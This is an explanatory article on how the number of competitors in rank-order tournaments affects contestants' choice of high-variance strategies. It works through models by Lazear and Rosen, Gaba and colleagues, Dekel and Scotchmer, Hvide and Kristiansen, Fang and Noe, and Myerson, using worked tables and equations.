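# Number of competitors and the choice of high-variance strategies in tournaments

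## Contests, prizes for rank, and what counts as a gamble

A contest, or tournament, is a competition that rewards contestants for their rank, not for the absolute quality of their results. Examples include tennis matches, promotion races inside companies, and patent races in which only the first inventor gets the patent. Contestants choose how hard to work and often how much risk to take. Economists have studied how the choice of risk depends on the prizes and the number of rivals. The answer matters for fund managers, athletes, engineers and, more recently, companies building advanced AI.

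In 1829 the Liverpool and Manchester Railway held a competition, the Rainhill Trials, to find the best locomotive design. A builder could enter a well-tested design that would perform much the same every time, or a novel one that might beat everything else but was also more likely to fail. Entering the novel design was a gamble, meaning a choice whose results are more spread out than those of the safe alternative. Economists also call this a high-variance strategy, and bettors call it a long shot.

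### Pay for rank and pay for results

Suppose an employer pays two workers $1 for each widget they assemble. A worker who makes 101 in a week earns $101, and one who makes 100 earns $100. Under this piece rate, 1 percent more output brings 1 percent more pay, a point Frank and Cook make with the same figures in the encyclopedia entry *Winner-Take-All Society*. Now suppose the employer instead pays $110 to whoever makes more widgets and $90 to the other. The difference in pay is then $20, whether the scores are 101 and 100 or 150 and 100.

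Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, analysed this second arrangement and called it a rank-order tournament, because "the margin of winning does not affect earnings." Their main model has only two players. Each worker's output is an average level, which the worker raises by investing in skills beforehand, plus luck. Extra skill raises a worker's expected earnings by improving the chance of winning. A slight edge in skill nearly decides the contest when luck plays a small part, but it matters much less when luck plays a large one.

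Say that, between two evenly matched workers, one more widget of average output raises the chance of winning by five percentage points. With $20 between the prizes, that widget is worth 0.05 × $20 = $1 to the worker, exactly what the piece rate paid. Lazear and Rosen's general condition is

C′(μ) = (W₁ − W₂) · g(0),

where μ is average output, C′(μ) is the cost of raising it a little further, W₁ and W₂ are the winning and losing prizes, and g(0) is the rate at which a small edge turns into a better chance of winning when the two are level (0.05 in the example). Competition between employers pushes the prize gap to the point where the right-hand side equals the value of a widget. Each worker then wins half the time and earns $100 on average. For workers who care only about their average earnings, the contest and the piece rate lead to the same skill and the same average pay.

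An employer might still prefer the contest because rank is often easier to observe than output. Salesmen, whose output is easy to count, typically work for piece rates, while executives compete for promotion. Lazear and Rosen use this to explain why a vice-president's salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, even though the person's skills have not tripled. The salary is a prize, and much of its effect is on the people still trying to win it.

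Workers in this model control only their average output. The spread of luck is the same for everyone, and nobody can change it. Lazear and Rosen say so in a footnote, adding that risk-averse workers would tend to play too safe if they could choose their risks. The working-paper version, Lazear and Rosen (1979), also titled *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, leaves the case in which workers can also affect variance "for some other occasion." It does extend the analysis to any number of players, and finds that the number of rivals doesn't affect efficiency because employers adjust the prizes to suit. The number matters when prizes are fixed and contestants choose their own risks, because an ordinary result is less likely to come first against many rivals.

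Lazear and Rosen also consider a bonus for beating a fixed standard, say 100 widgets. The right bonus gives the same incentive to invest as the contest does. But this scheme isn't a contest in the sense defined above, because workers have to beat the standard rather than each other, and the standard stays at 100 even if the employer hires ten more people.

### One prize, several prizes, more contestants

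In a winner-take-all contest, only the first rank earns a prize. For example, five workers might compete for $500 that goes to the best of them, while the other four get nothing. Frank and Cook use the phrase more loosely, for any market in which small differences in performance often lead to very large differences in reward. One of their examples is music, where recordings let the world's best musicians be heard everywhere at once.

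*Winning ways* (Fang, Ke and colleagues, 2024) measures each prize by its value minus the value of the lowest prize. On that measure, a contest that pays one worker $110 and the other $90 is also winner-take-all, because both workers get $90 whatever happens and compete only for the extra $20.

Many contests have several winners, so the useful number is the winner proportion, the number of prizes divided by the number of contestants. Adding competitors can lower this proportion or leave it unchanged. If a contest with two players and one prize gains 18 players and no prizes, the winner proportion falls from one half to one twentieth. Fang and colleagues call this entry, and it happens when a product-design competition lets in more firms. If the contest instead gains 18 players and nine prizes, it has ten winners among 20 players, and the proportion stays at one half. They call this scaling,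 which is closer to what happens when a league table sorts law schools into thirds and the number of schools grows.

Competitors can be rewarded for rank even when no organiser awards prizes. Fang and colleagues cite research showing that money flows into a mutual fund when its Morningstar ranking rises, and that applications to a law school increase after it rises in the *U.S. News* rankings.

### Same average, different spread

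A contestant might choose between a certain result of 1 and a gamble that yields 5 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise. The gamble's average is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 0 = 1, the same as the certain result, so the two options differ only in spread.

Osborne (2004), in the textbook chapter *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, compares $100 for sure with a one-in-ten chance of $1,000. A person who is indifferent between these is risk neutral, meaning that only the average matters to them. A risk-neutral worker on a piece rate has no reason to prefer either the sure 1 or the one-in-five chance of 5. In a contest, even a risk-neutral person may strongly prefer one option, because they want a high rank and two options with the same average can give very different chances of getting it.

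Dispersion is how spread out a contestant's possible results are. The most common measure is variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The long shot has a four-in-five chance of finishing 1 below its mean and a one-in-five chance of finishing 4 above it, so its variance is (4 × 1 + 1 × 16) / 5 = 4. The sure thing has a variance of 0.

Moving from the sure 1 to the long shot is a mean-preserving spread, a change that makes results more spread out but keeps their average the same. The idea comes from Rothschild and Stiglitz's *Increasing Risk* (1970), which describes it as replacing one of a lottery ticket's payoffs with another ticket that is worth the same on average. For example, replacing a sure 1 with a one-in-five chance of 5 keeps the average at 1 and raises the variance from 0 to 4. Replacing the 5 with a coin flip between 10 and 0 then gives a one-in-ten chance of 10, which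 still averages 1 but has a variance of 9.

Rothschild and Stiglitz proved that the same changes can be described in two other ways. Probability moves from the middle of the range to the two ends while the average stays the same, or, equivalently, every risk-averse person likes the new option no better than the old one. An option can have a higher variance without meeting these conditions. For example, the one-in-five chance of 5 and a coin flip that gains 4 or loses 2 both average 1, but the long shot has a variance of 4 and the coin flip has a variance of 9. A risk-averse person who values any result above 4 as if it were 4 would still prefer the coin flip, which is worth 1 to them, to the long shot, which is worth 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. Neither gamble is a mean-preserving spread of the other. A contestant who needs more than 4 to win would prefer the long shot, because the coin flip never gains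 more than 4, so it is worth checking whether a study measures risk by variance or by Rothschild and Stiglitz's stricter test.

Two gambles with the same average and variance can still differ in skewness. A positively skewed gamble, such as a lottery ticket, has many poor results and a few very good ones. A negatively skewed gamble usually turns out a little better than average and occasionally much worse. Statisticians often compute skewness as the average cubed difference from the mean, divided by the cube of the standard deviation (the square root of the variance).

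| Option | Average | Variance | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for certain | 1 | 0 | none |
| 5 with chance 1/5, otherwise 0 | 1 | 4 | +1.5 |
| 3 or −1, equal chances | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2 with chance 4/5, otherwise −3 | 1 | 4 | −1.5 |
| 4 or −2, equal chances | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 10 with chance 1/10, otherwise 0 | 1 | 9 | about +2.7 |

Many older models of risk-taking in contests let contestants choose only the variance of a symmetric gamble, one with zero skewness. Fang and colleagues drop that restriction.

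### When everyone else is choosing too

Whether a contestant should gamble depends on what the other contestants do, and they face the same choice. Game theorists therefore look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing only their own strategy. Nash (1951) defined this concept in *Non-Cooperative Games*. In a symmetric equilibrium, all contestants follow the same strategy.

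Some games have no equilibrium in which everyone chooses the same action with certainty. In an example from Osborne, two people each choose X or Y, and each gets 1 if their choices differ and 0 if they match. If both choose X, either one could switch and get 1 instead of 0, so "both choose X" is not an equilibrium. "Both choose Y" fails for the same reason. But if each flips a fair coin to decide, each expects one half from either action, so neither can gain by doing anything else.

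The coin flip is a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each option. Nash wrote such a strategy as a list of these probabilities, so a contestant who gambles three times in ten and otherwise plays safe has the mixed strategy (0.3, 0.7). He proved that every game with finitely many players and options has an equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. If the players also have the same options and the same payoff rules, at least one equilibrium is symmetric.

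A 30 percent probability of gambling can mean that each contestant chooses at random, though it may seem odd to imagine a firm's directors picking research plans by rolling dice. Osborne offers another reading, in which each person always does the same thing and 30 percent of the population from which the contestants come are gamblers. Under either reading, somebody who meets one contestant at random has a 30 percent chance of facing one who gambles.

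### Three separate questions

"Do more competitors lead to more risk-taking?" could mean any of the following:

- How likely is each contestant to gamble? This can go up or down as rivals join, because newcomers change both the result needed to win and what the existing contestants expect of one another.
- How likely is it that anyone gambles? This can rise while each contestant grows more cautious, because a larger field contains more people who might do it.
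- How extreme are the gambles? These can become wilder with no change in the number of gamblers, because somebody who already takes long shots can move to longer ones.

When a field grows, each contestant can become less likely to gamble while the chance that at least one gambles rises. Suppose, hypothetically, that two contestants each gamble with probability 50 percent, independently of each other. The chance that at least one gambles is 1 − 0.5² = 75 percent. If the field grows to ten and each contestant's probability falls to 20 percent, that chance rises to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent. If each contestant's probability falls to 10 percent instead, the chance drops to about 65 percent. Whether it rises or falls therefore depends on how much more cautious each contestant becomes.

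Adding people to a group can make it less likely that anyone acts. In an example from Osborne, several people witness a crime, and each wants the police to know but would rather someone else called. In the symmetric equilibrium, every witness must be indifferent between calling and staying quiet, so the chance that nobody else calls must equal the cost of calling divided by the value of the police being told, for any number of witnesses. As the group grows, each witness becomes less likely to call, and the police become less likely to hear about the crime. If the cost is a quarter of the value, two witnesses each call with probability 75 percent, and the police hear about the crime about 94 percent of the time. With five witnesses, each calls with probability 29 percent, and the police hear about it only 82 percent of the time. Contestants have different reasons for gambling than witnesses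 have for calling, so the example does not predict what happens in contests.

The size of the gambles needs to be measured separately from the number of contestants who gamble. Suppose exactly one contestant gambles both before and after new rivals arrive, but the gamble changes from a one-in-five chance of 5 to a one-in-fifty chance of 50. The average is still 1, but the variance rises from 4 to 49. A study that only counted gamblers would record no change.

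## Why extra rivals make a gamble pay

When a contest has only one prize, a contestant must beat every rival to win. An ordinary result often beats two rivals but rarely beats nine. Against nine, she loses little by risking a poor result, since an ordinary one would probably lose anyway, and she gains a lot from a small chance of an exceptional one.

### The chance of beating everyone

Suppose that every rival's result follows the same probability distribution and that the rivals' luck is independent, so one rival's good day makes nobody else's more likely. Let F(x) be the chance that a given rival scores less than x. A contestant who scores x beats one rival with probability F(x), two rivals with probability F(x) × F(x), and all of them with probability

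F(x)ⁿ⁻¹,

where n is the number of contestants, including her.

Suppose each rival is equally likely to score anything between 0 and 100, so the probability F(x) that a rival scores below x is 0.5 at 50 and 0.8 at 80. A contestant can score 50 for certain or take an even chance of 20 or 80, which also averages 50.

| Contestants | Chance of winning with a sure 50 | Chance of winning with the coin flip |
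|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 25% | 34% |
| 5 | 6.3% | 20.6% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 6.7% |

Against one rival, losing 30 points would lower her chance of winning by as much as gaining 30 points would raise it. Against two, a bad flip lowers her chance by 21 percentage points, from 25 percent to 4 percent, while a good flip raises it by 39, to 64 percent. In a field of ten, a bad flip lowers her chance by only 0.2 percentage points, because a score of 50 had almost no chance of winning, and a good flip raises it by 13.

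The coin flip wins more often because the graph of F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ is convex, meaning that each extra point of score adds more to the chance of winning than the point before it. By Jensen's inequality, a contestant on a convex stretch of the curve has a better chance of winning if she gambles between its two ends than if she gets the gamble's average score for certain. Where the curve bends downward, she does better with the sure score. Fang and Noe (2018) build their analysis of contests on this step in *Lowering the bar and limiting the field*.

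Calculus shows how the number of rivals enters. The curvature of F(x)ⁿ⁻¹ is

(n − 1) · F(x)ⁿ⁻³ · [(n − 2) · f(x)² + F(x) · f′(x)],

where f(x) measures how thickly rivals' results cluster around x and f′(x) is its slope. A positive value means that the curve bends upward. The term with (n − 2) is zero when there is one rival and grows with every rival after that, so new rivals push the curve towards bending upward.

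If rivals' results follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), the graph of a contestant's chance of winning against their own score bends upward at low scores and downward at high ones, where the chance nears its limit of 100 percent. With one rival, the bend changes direction at the rival's average score. The change comes about 0.5 standard deviations above the average with two rivals, 0.9 with four, and 1.4 with nine. A contestant of average ability is therefore at the point of change against one rival and well within the upward-bending part against nine.

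### One contestant doubles her spread

In the next example, every rival's result is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. One contestant has the same average as her rivals but doubles her standard deviation to 2, perhaps by swapping a proven method for an experimental one. The table gives her chance of winning. The last column shows how far her average could fall, in rivals' standard deviations, before the gamble stopped improving that chance.

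| Contestants | Chance if she stays like the others | Chance if she doubles her spread | Average she could give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 3 | 33.3% | 39.8% | about 0.4 |
| 5 | 20% | 31.4% | about 0.75 |
| 10 | 10% | 23.9% | about 1.2 |

Against a single rival, gambling neither helps nor hurts her. It makes very good and very bad results more likely by the same amount, so she still wins half the time. In a field of ten, the same gamble more than doubles her chance of winning. She would be better off gambling even if the experimental method were worse on average by a full standard deviation, but with that disadvantage she would not be better off gambling in a field of five.

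With three contestants, her chance of winning when her standard deviation is s is exactly

1/4 + arcsin(s² / (1 + s²)) / 2π.

This gives 39.8 percent when s is 2, 42.8 percent when s is 3 and 47.8 percent when s is 10. However many rivals she has, her chance of winning approaches 50 percent as her spread grows without limit, because her result will almost certainly be far above everyone else's or far below, with equal probability.

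These gains depend on the others keeping their spread unchanged. If everyone doubles theirs, each contestant again wins with probability 1/n. Nobody gains by going back, though. With three contestants, one who returned to a standard deviation of 1 while the other two stayed at 2 would win only 28 percent of the time. Any of them could gain by doubling again, so contestants end up with far more risk and the same chances they started with. Nothing in this simple setting stops the process. Economists who model it therefore have to cap the spread, limit how low results can fall or penalize risk-taking.

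March (1991), in *Exploration & Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, simulated contests between one organisation and a field of identical competitors, using 5,000 simulations to estimate each chance of winning. Against one competitor, better average performance always helped and a change in variance had no effect. Against several, a large enough increase in variance could make up for a lower average. In the limit of infinitely many competitors, the average became irrelevant.

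March argued that learning, through standard procedures and better information, usually makes an organisation more reliable, which helps it avoid coming last. But if learning also reduces the chance of an exceptional result, it can make the organisation less likely to come first, even while its average improves. He also expected organisations with low averages to give up some of that average for a better chance of an outstanding result, which would force more talented competitors to do the same. The argument doesn't depend on a bell curve, because for distributions of any shape, the chance of finishing first depends more on the upper tail, the part that holds the very best results, as the number of competitors grows.

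A contestant who is better than her rivals has a reason to play safe, since she would lose mainly through bad luck. Tsetlin, Gaba and Winkler (2004), in *Strategic Choice of Variability in Multiround Contests and Contests with Handicaps*, found that a contestant should maximise variability in a weak position and minimise it in a strong one. Extra rivals can turn a strong position into a weak one. Suppose her average is one standard deviation above that of each rival. Against one rival, she wins 76 percent of the time if her spread is the same as the rival's and 67 percent if she doubles it, so she should play safe. Against nine, she wins 34 percent of the time with the same spread and 41 percent with double. Although she is better than each of the nine, the best score among them is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above their average, which is higher than her own average.

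### More prizes and the one-half rule

If several contestants win, a contestant only has to beat enough rivals to make the cut, even if she loses to the best one. In a large field where the top 20 percent win, the cut-off lies about 0.84 standard deviations above the average. Doubling the spread of her results raises her chance of clearing it from 20 percent to 34 percent. If the top 80 percent win, the cut-off lies 0.84 standard deviations below the average. She would probably clear it without gambling, and doubling her spread lowers her chance from 80 percent to 66 percent.

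Small contests work the same way. When three contestants compete for two prizes, each wins a prize unless she comes last. If one of them doubles her spread, her chance of coming last rises from 33.3 to 39.8 percent, as does her chance of coming first, so her chance of a prize falls from 66.7 to 60.2 percent.

Gaba, Tsetlin and Winkler (2004), in *Modifying Variability and Correlations in Winner-Take-All Contests*, showed that a contestant should choose the riskier distribution when fewer than half of the contestants win, and the less risky one when more than half win. This is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best for her whatever the others choose. When there are few winners, she also does better if her results are less correlated with everyone else's.

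*Risk Behavior in Response to Quotas and Contests* (Gaba and Kalra, 1999) gives an earlier form of the rule for sales representatives, who can either look after a small set of existing customers, which is low-risk, or spend the same effort trying to win large customers from competitors. A contest in which only the top few win, or a high sales quota, favours pursuing large customers, while a contest in which most people win, or a low quota, favours looking after existing ones. The rule can hold even for people who dislike risk, because someone who would refuse a gamble under a piece rate may find it worth taking if it makes a prize more likely. In two experiments that varied the proportion of winners, only a few subjects departed from the prediction.

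Under the one-half rule, adding contestants changes the best strategy only around the point where half of them win. In a contest with ten prizes, everyone should play as safe as possible with 15 or 19 contestants and take as much risk as possible with 21 or 200. With one prize, only the third contestant matters, because the proportion of winners falls from one half to one third. Scaling a contest, which adds prizes in proportion to contestants, never changes the best strategy.

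Fang and colleagues attribute these jumps between no risk and maximum risk to allowing only symmetric gambles. A contestant who can only widen or narrow a symmetric distribution of results has no reason to choose a level of risk in between. Gaba and colleagues have to limit the possible results for a maximum level of risk to exist. When contestants can choose distributions of any shape with the same average, each new rival leads them to take somewhat more risk.

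The rule also assumes that gambling leaves the average unchanged. If the riskier option is worse on average, adding rivals continues to affect the choice well beyond the third rival, as the last column of the table above shows. For example, someone who must lower her average performance by one standard deviation to double her spread should refuse the gamble in a field of five but accept it in a field of ten.

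### Groups of two and groups of many

A person may take risks out of habit or upbringing without calculating the odds, and economists have asked whether contests would spread such habits. *On the Evolution of Attitudes towards Risk in Winner-Take-All Games* (Dekel and Scotchmer, 1999) models animals that each inherit a choice among a fixed set of lotteries. In every generation, a very large population splits at random into groups of equal size. The animal with the best result in each group produces all of that group's offspring, which inherit its choice. A lottery spreads if the animals that choose it always win more than their share of contests. For example, three such animals in a group of five must together have more than a 60 percent chance of producing the winner.

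It might seem obvious that the riskiest choice would spread, but in groups of two it need not. Compare three options built from Dekel and Scotchmer's examples, all with an average of 1:

- a certain result of 1
- a modest gamble that yields 1.5 two times in three and 0 otherwise
- a long shot that yields 2.5 one time in three and 0.25 otherwise

The modest gamble beats the certain result two times in three. The certain result beats the long shot two times in three, because the long shot usually yields 0.25. But the long shot beats the modest gamble five times in nine. As in rock-paper-scissors, no option is favored against both of the others. A two-player contest can therefore reward either more risk or less, depending on the possible outcomes of the available gambles and their probabilities.

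In large groups, the long shot wins out. In Dekel and Scotchmer's terms, one lottery "tail-dominates" another if it is more likely to exceed some level and at least as likely to exceed every higher level. The long shot tail-dominates the other two options because neither of them can yield more than 1.5. They proved that, once groups are large enough, a tail-dominating lottery wins more than its share against any mixture of the others and takes over the population.

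When players choose between the long shot and the certain result, "large enough" means five players. In a group of four, a lone long-shot player wins one time in three, which is more than a fair share of 25 percent. But if three players take the long shot, the last safe player wins whenever they all fail, which happens 30 percent of the time and is also more than a fair share. In a group of five, the last safe player needs four failures, which happen 19.8 percent of the time, just under a fair share of 20 percent. The long shot then does better than its share in every mix of safe and long-shot players. If the exceptional result were rarer, the group would have to be larger.

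Dekel and Scotchmer found a weaker effect when one contest covers the entire population. Suppose one type of animal scores 1 or 2 and another scores 0 or 2, each with equal chances. In small groups the first type gradually takes over, because it wins whenever nobody scores a 2. But in a single huge contest somebody almost always scores a 2, so the difference between 1 and 0 almost never matters, and the population swings back and forth between the two types. For a gamble to take over in such a contest, it must be able to produce results that the alternative can't.

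### A safe plan against a long shot

Many real choices are starker than one between a wider and a narrower bell curve. A novel locomotive at Rainhill, for example, might break down. The simplified contest below is an original illustration, not a model from the literature.

There are n contestants and one prize. Playing safe always gives the same result. Gambling gives a better result with probability q and a worse one otherwise. Contestants who tie for first place share the prize, or equivalently draw lots for it.

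If everybody plays safe, they all tie, and each contestant wins with probability 1/n. Someone who switches to the gamble wins whenever it succeeds, so her chance becomes q. Switching pays if

q > 1/n.

Among equally matched contestants, a gamble that wins the tournament one time in five lowers a contestant's chance of winning in a field of four, leaves it unchanged in a field of five and raises it in a field of six. A gamble that wins one time in fifty raises that chance only when there are at least 51 contestants.

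If two contestants gamble and both succeed, they have to share the prize, so it may not be worthwhile for everyone to gamble. In that case, the symmetric equilibrium is a mixed strategy, in which each contestant gambles with some probability p.

To find p, look at who gets the prize. All contestants use the same strategy, so each wins with probability 1/n on average. In a mixed equilibrium gambling and playing safe must be equally good, so a gambler also wins with probability 1/n. On average there are np gamblers, and together they win the prize with probability np × 1/n = p. But their chance of winning can also be worked out directly. A gambler gets the prize if at least one gamble succeeds, or if everybody gambles and every gamble fails. Setting the two expressions equal gives

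p = 1 − (1 − pq)ⁿ + (p(1 − q))ⁿ.

(1 − pq)ⁿ is the chance that nobody gambles successfully, and (p(1 − q))ⁿ is the chance that everybody gambles and fails. The solutions for q = 0.2 are as follows.

| Contestants | Chance that each one gambles | Chance that at least one gambles | Chance that at least one gamble succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.37 | 94% | 37% |
| 8 | 0.73 | over 99.9% | 72% |
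| 10 | 0.90 | over 99.9% | 86% |
| 13 | 1 | 100% | 95% |

With five contestants, nobody gambles. When a sixth joins, each still plays safe 63 percent of the time, but the chance that all six play safe is 0.63⁶, or about 6 percent. The chance that at least one gambles therefore rises from zero to about 94 percent. Adding more contestants can raise that chance only slightly, while each contestant's own probability of gambling keeps rising until it reaches 1.

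Every contestant gambles with certainty when a lone safe player would win no more than a fair share of the time, 1/n. The safe player wins only if the gambles of all n − 1 rivals fail, so the condition is (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 1/n, where q is the chance that a gamble succeeds. With q = 0.2 and 12 contestants, the safe player wins 8.6 percent of the time, slightly more than the fair share of 8.3 percent. With 13 contestants, the safe player wins 6.9 percent of the time, less than the fair share of 7.7 percent, so everyone gambles.

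This calculation used only the order of the results. Suppose the safe design scores 100, while the novel one scores 101 if it works and 0 if it doesn't. The gamble averages 20.2, so no worker on a piece rate would choose it. Yet six contestants will gamble some of the time, and 13 will all gamble. If all 13 gamble, an organiser who keeps only the best design gets 101 with a probability of 94.5 percent and nothing usable otherwise. That averages about 95, compared with 100 from asking one builder for the safe design.

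If a successful novel design scored 200 instead of 101, the organiser would get an average of 189 from the same 13 gamblers. The contestants would behave the same way, because beating the safe design by one point wins the prize just as surely as beating it by a hundred. So their willingness to gamble doesn't show whether the gambles benefit the organiser.

### Does the better contestant still win?

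The contestants in that example were equally able. An organiser who wants to find the best person for a job hopes that the candidates differ in ability and that the contest will reveal how. Adding candidates raises the chance of having a strong one, but it can also lead weak ones to gamble, which makes the ranking less informative.

*Risk Taking in Selection Contests* (Hvide and Kristiansen, 2000 working paper; published in *Games and Economic Behavior*, 2003) compares these two effects in a model. Each contestant has high or low ability and knows only their own type. Results come in four grades. Playing safe gives a high-ability contestant the second-best grade and a low-ability one the third-best. Gambling gives either type the best grade or the worst, and high-ability contestants succeed more often. Only the top result in the contest earns a prize.

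In the main example, half of all potential contestants have high ability. A gamble succeeds 25 percent of the time for the high type and 20 percent of the time for the low type. With two contestants, everybody plays safe. A low-ability contestant who plays safe can't beat a high-ability rival, but half the time the rival also has low ability and they split the prize, so playing safe is worth a 25 percent chance of winning. Gambling would win only 20 percent of the time. Because everybody plays safe, a high-ability contestant wins unless both have low ability, so the probability that one wins is 75 percent.

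When a third contestant joins, a low-ability contestant who plays safe ties for the win only if both rivals also have low ability. The three then split the prize, so playing safe yields an expected 1/12 of it, or about 8 percent. The 20 percent gamble is now much better. In the new equilibrium, every low-ability contestant gambles and the high-ability ones still play safe.

| Contestants in the field | Probability of this field | Chance that a high-ability contestant wins |
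|---|---|---|
| Three high | 1/8 | 100% |
| Two high, one low | 3/8 | 80% |
| One high, two low | 3/8 | 64% |
| Three low | 1/8 | 0% |

Averaged over the four kinds of field, the chance that a high-ability contestant wins is 66.5 percent with three contestants, down from 75 percent with two. Hvide and Kristiansen's working paper gives 48.5 percent for three contestants because its sum counts only two of the three possible orderings of each mixed field, but its conclusion still holds with the corrected figure. If the low-ability contestants had kept playing safe, the third entrant would have raised the chance to 87.5 percent, so their change in behaviour more than cancelled the benefit of a larger pool.

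With three contestants, those with low ability gamble, so at least one contestant gambles unless all three have high ability. The chance of this rises from zero with two contestants to 87.5 percent with three.

Adding many more contestants doesn't make the contest good at selecting high-ability people. Hvide and Kristiansen use Dekel and Scotchmer's result to show that in a sufficiently large field everybody gambles, even those of high ability. The winner is then someone whose gamble succeeded, and has high ability with probability 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.20), or 5/9. An organiser choosing from an unlimited field would do only slightly better than picking a name at random, which finds a high-ability person half the time, and considerably worse than running a contest between two people.

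Hvide and Kristiansen deliberately kept their model simple after trying others, including one with normally distributed results and no limit on variance. In that version, a weak contestant could raise their variance enough to guarantee themselves a 1/n chance of winning whatever the strong ones did, and the contest became a lottery. To check that their findings didn't depend on having only four grades, they also ran simulations with normally distributed results, three levels of ability and a fixed choice between a safe and a risky project with the same average. A third contestant could again reduce the chance that the ablest type won, this time by leading those of middling ability to gamble, but only for some combinations of parameters.

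Fang and Noe (2018), in a later version of their paper titled *Less competition, more meritocracy?*, object that the example depends on the two particular strategies that Hvide and Kristiansen allow. They let contestants choose any distribution of results with a given average and reach a more general but less dramatic conclusion. Beyond a threshold number of contestants, adding more of the same quality never raises the expected ability of the winner, because the extra risk-taking cancels the benefit of a larger pool. When contestants cannot choose their risks, a larger pool always produces a better winner on average.

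The two results have different implications for hiring a chief executive. In Hvide and Kristiansen's example, a firm with two good internal candidates might do worse by adding a third. Under Fang and Noe's result, once internal competition is fierce enough, outside candidates of the same average quality add only risk, and the firm does strictly worse only if outsiders are less likely than insiders to be capable.

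## How extreme the gambles become when contestants choose their own odds

The one-half rule covers only symmetric gambles, but an engineer or a fund manager often has more freedom. She can make one large bet or several small ones, accept a small chance of disaster for a slightly better ordinary result, or stop gambling once she is ahead. If contestants can choose any odds that leave their average result unchanged, they all gamble, even in a contest of two, and extra rivals change only how extreme the gambles are.

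### Bidding for votes

The equilibrium for this kind of contest comes from a model of elections in Myerson (1993), *Incentives to Cultivate Favored Minorities Under Alternative Electoral Systems*. Each candidate can draw offers to voters from any distribution with an average of 1 and no negative offers. If each voter backs whoever offers them the most, each vote is a winner-take-all contest.

A candidate who promises every voter 1 loses to a rival who promises 1.25 to four-fifths of them and nothing to the rest. That plan loses to one that offers slightly more than 1.25 to slightly fewer voters. A rival can beat any predictable offer with a slightly higher one, so candidates have to randomise.

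With two candidates, the solution is to draw each offer at random between 0 and 2, with every value equally likely. Laslier and Picard (2000), in *Distributive politics*, trace this two-player problem to a probability course the mathematician Émile Borel gave in Paris in 1936–37. In their proof, an offer of y up to 2 wins against such a rival with probability y/2. An offer above 2 wins no more often than an offer of 2, so any plan whose offers average 1 wins at most half the votes.

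Fang and colleagues showed that the same equilibrium applies to general contests with any number of contestants. In their model, each contestant has a fixed average result, m, which reflects her ability, and can choose any distribution of non-negative results with that average. The model has exactly one symmetric equilibrium for every set of unequal prizes.

### Why the payoff must be a straight line

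Let P(x) be the chance that a result of x wins a single prize when all rivals follow the equilibrium strategy. We can work out the shape of P by considering a few ways a contestant could depart from that strategy.

Contestants can't all put a positive probability on the same exact result. If they all scored exactly 1 some of the time, any one of them could switch to 1.001 and win those ties while barely changing her average.

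The range of results can't have gaps either. If nobody ever scored between 1 and 2, a result of 2 would win no more often than a result of 1. A contestant would do better to score 1 instead of 2 and, in exchange, raise her chance of something higher. The same argument rules out a gap just above zero, so the results run from 0 up to some maximum.

Suppose that a result of 0 never wins, a result of 1 wins 20 percent of the time and a result of 2 wins 60 percent. An even chance of 0 or 2 wins 30 percent of the time, so nobody would aim for 1. If 1 won 40 percent of the time instead, nobody would gamble between 0 and 2. Contestants use all three results only if 1 wins exactly 30 percent of the time. The same holds for any three results in the range, so P(x) must be a straight line. Wherever P(x) curves upward, contestants gamble between lower and higher results until their gambling makes it straight.

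The line starts at zero, because the lowest result never wins. On a straight line, the average chance of winning equals the chance at the average result. Each contestant wins 1/n of the time, so P(m) = 1/n. The line therefore reaches certainty at nm:

P(x) = x/(nm).

If G(x) is the chance that one rival scores below x, then P(x) is also G(x)ⁿ⁻¹, as before. Setting the two equal gives

G(x) = (x/(nm))^(1/(n−1)), for x between 0 and nm.

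When three contestants must each average 1 and two of them play the equilibrium strategy, the third wins one time in three with a sure result of 1, an even chance of 0 or 2, or a one-in-three chance of 3 and otherwise 0. A one-in-four chance of 4 wins only one time in four, because a result of 3 already beats both opponents. No gamble wins more than one time in three, so no contestant has a reason to leave the equilibrium.

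### One large success and many near-failures

With n contestants and an average result of m, the variance is m²(n − 1)²/(2n − 1), the expected best result is m·n²/(2n − 1), and the median is m·n/2ⁿ⁻¹. The table uses m = 1.

| Contestants | Highest possible result | Variance | Median result | Expected best result | Chance that anyone scores above 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.33 | 1 | 1.33 | 0 |
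| 3 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.75 | 1.8 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.78 | 0.31 | 2.78 | 24% |
| 10 | 10 | 4.26 | 0.02 | 5.26 | 64% |
| 20 | 20 | 9.26 | under 0.0001 | 10.26 | 82% |

In a contest of ten, the results add up to 10 on average. The winner averages 5.26, the runner-up 2.63 and the third-placed contestant 1.24, which leaves 0.87 for the other seven combined. About 60 percent of results are below a tenth of the average result, compared with 5 percent in a contest of two.

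The best result would improve with more contestants even if nobody changed strategy, because more attempts give more chances of a good result. If ten contestants kept to the two-person strategy, the best result would average 1.82. The rest of the increase, from 1.82 to 5.26, comes from contestants choosing gambles with longer odds.

Each contestant's chance of scoring above 4 rises from 5.4 percent in a field of five to 9.7 percent in a field of ten, then falls to 8.1 percent in a field of 20. In the largest field, contestants give up some of their chances of a 5 or a 6 for a smaller chance of a 15. The chance that at least one contestant scores above 4 still rises, from 64 percent in a field of ten to 82 percent in a field of 20.

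Having more candidates also encourages narrow bets in elections. In an example from Myerson's *Theoretical comparisons of electoral systems* (1999), the winner can either give voters an average of 1 euro each or spend the money on a public good worth more than 1 euro to each of them. When each voter has one vote and takes all the candidates seriously, the candidates will all promise the public good only if its value in euros to each voter exceeds the number of candidates. Suppose it is worth 8 euros to each voter and there are ten candidates. One of them can promise 9 euros each to a ninth of the voters and get 11 percent of the vote, while the other nine promise the public good and get just under 10 percent each. Against a single opponent, the same promise would lose badly. Myerson also notes that elections of this kind tend to have only two serious candidates, so the incentive may seldom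 be that strong in practice. Giertz, using the 1993 model, finds that income inequality after the election rises with the number of parties, and rises faster under plurality voting than under proportional representation.

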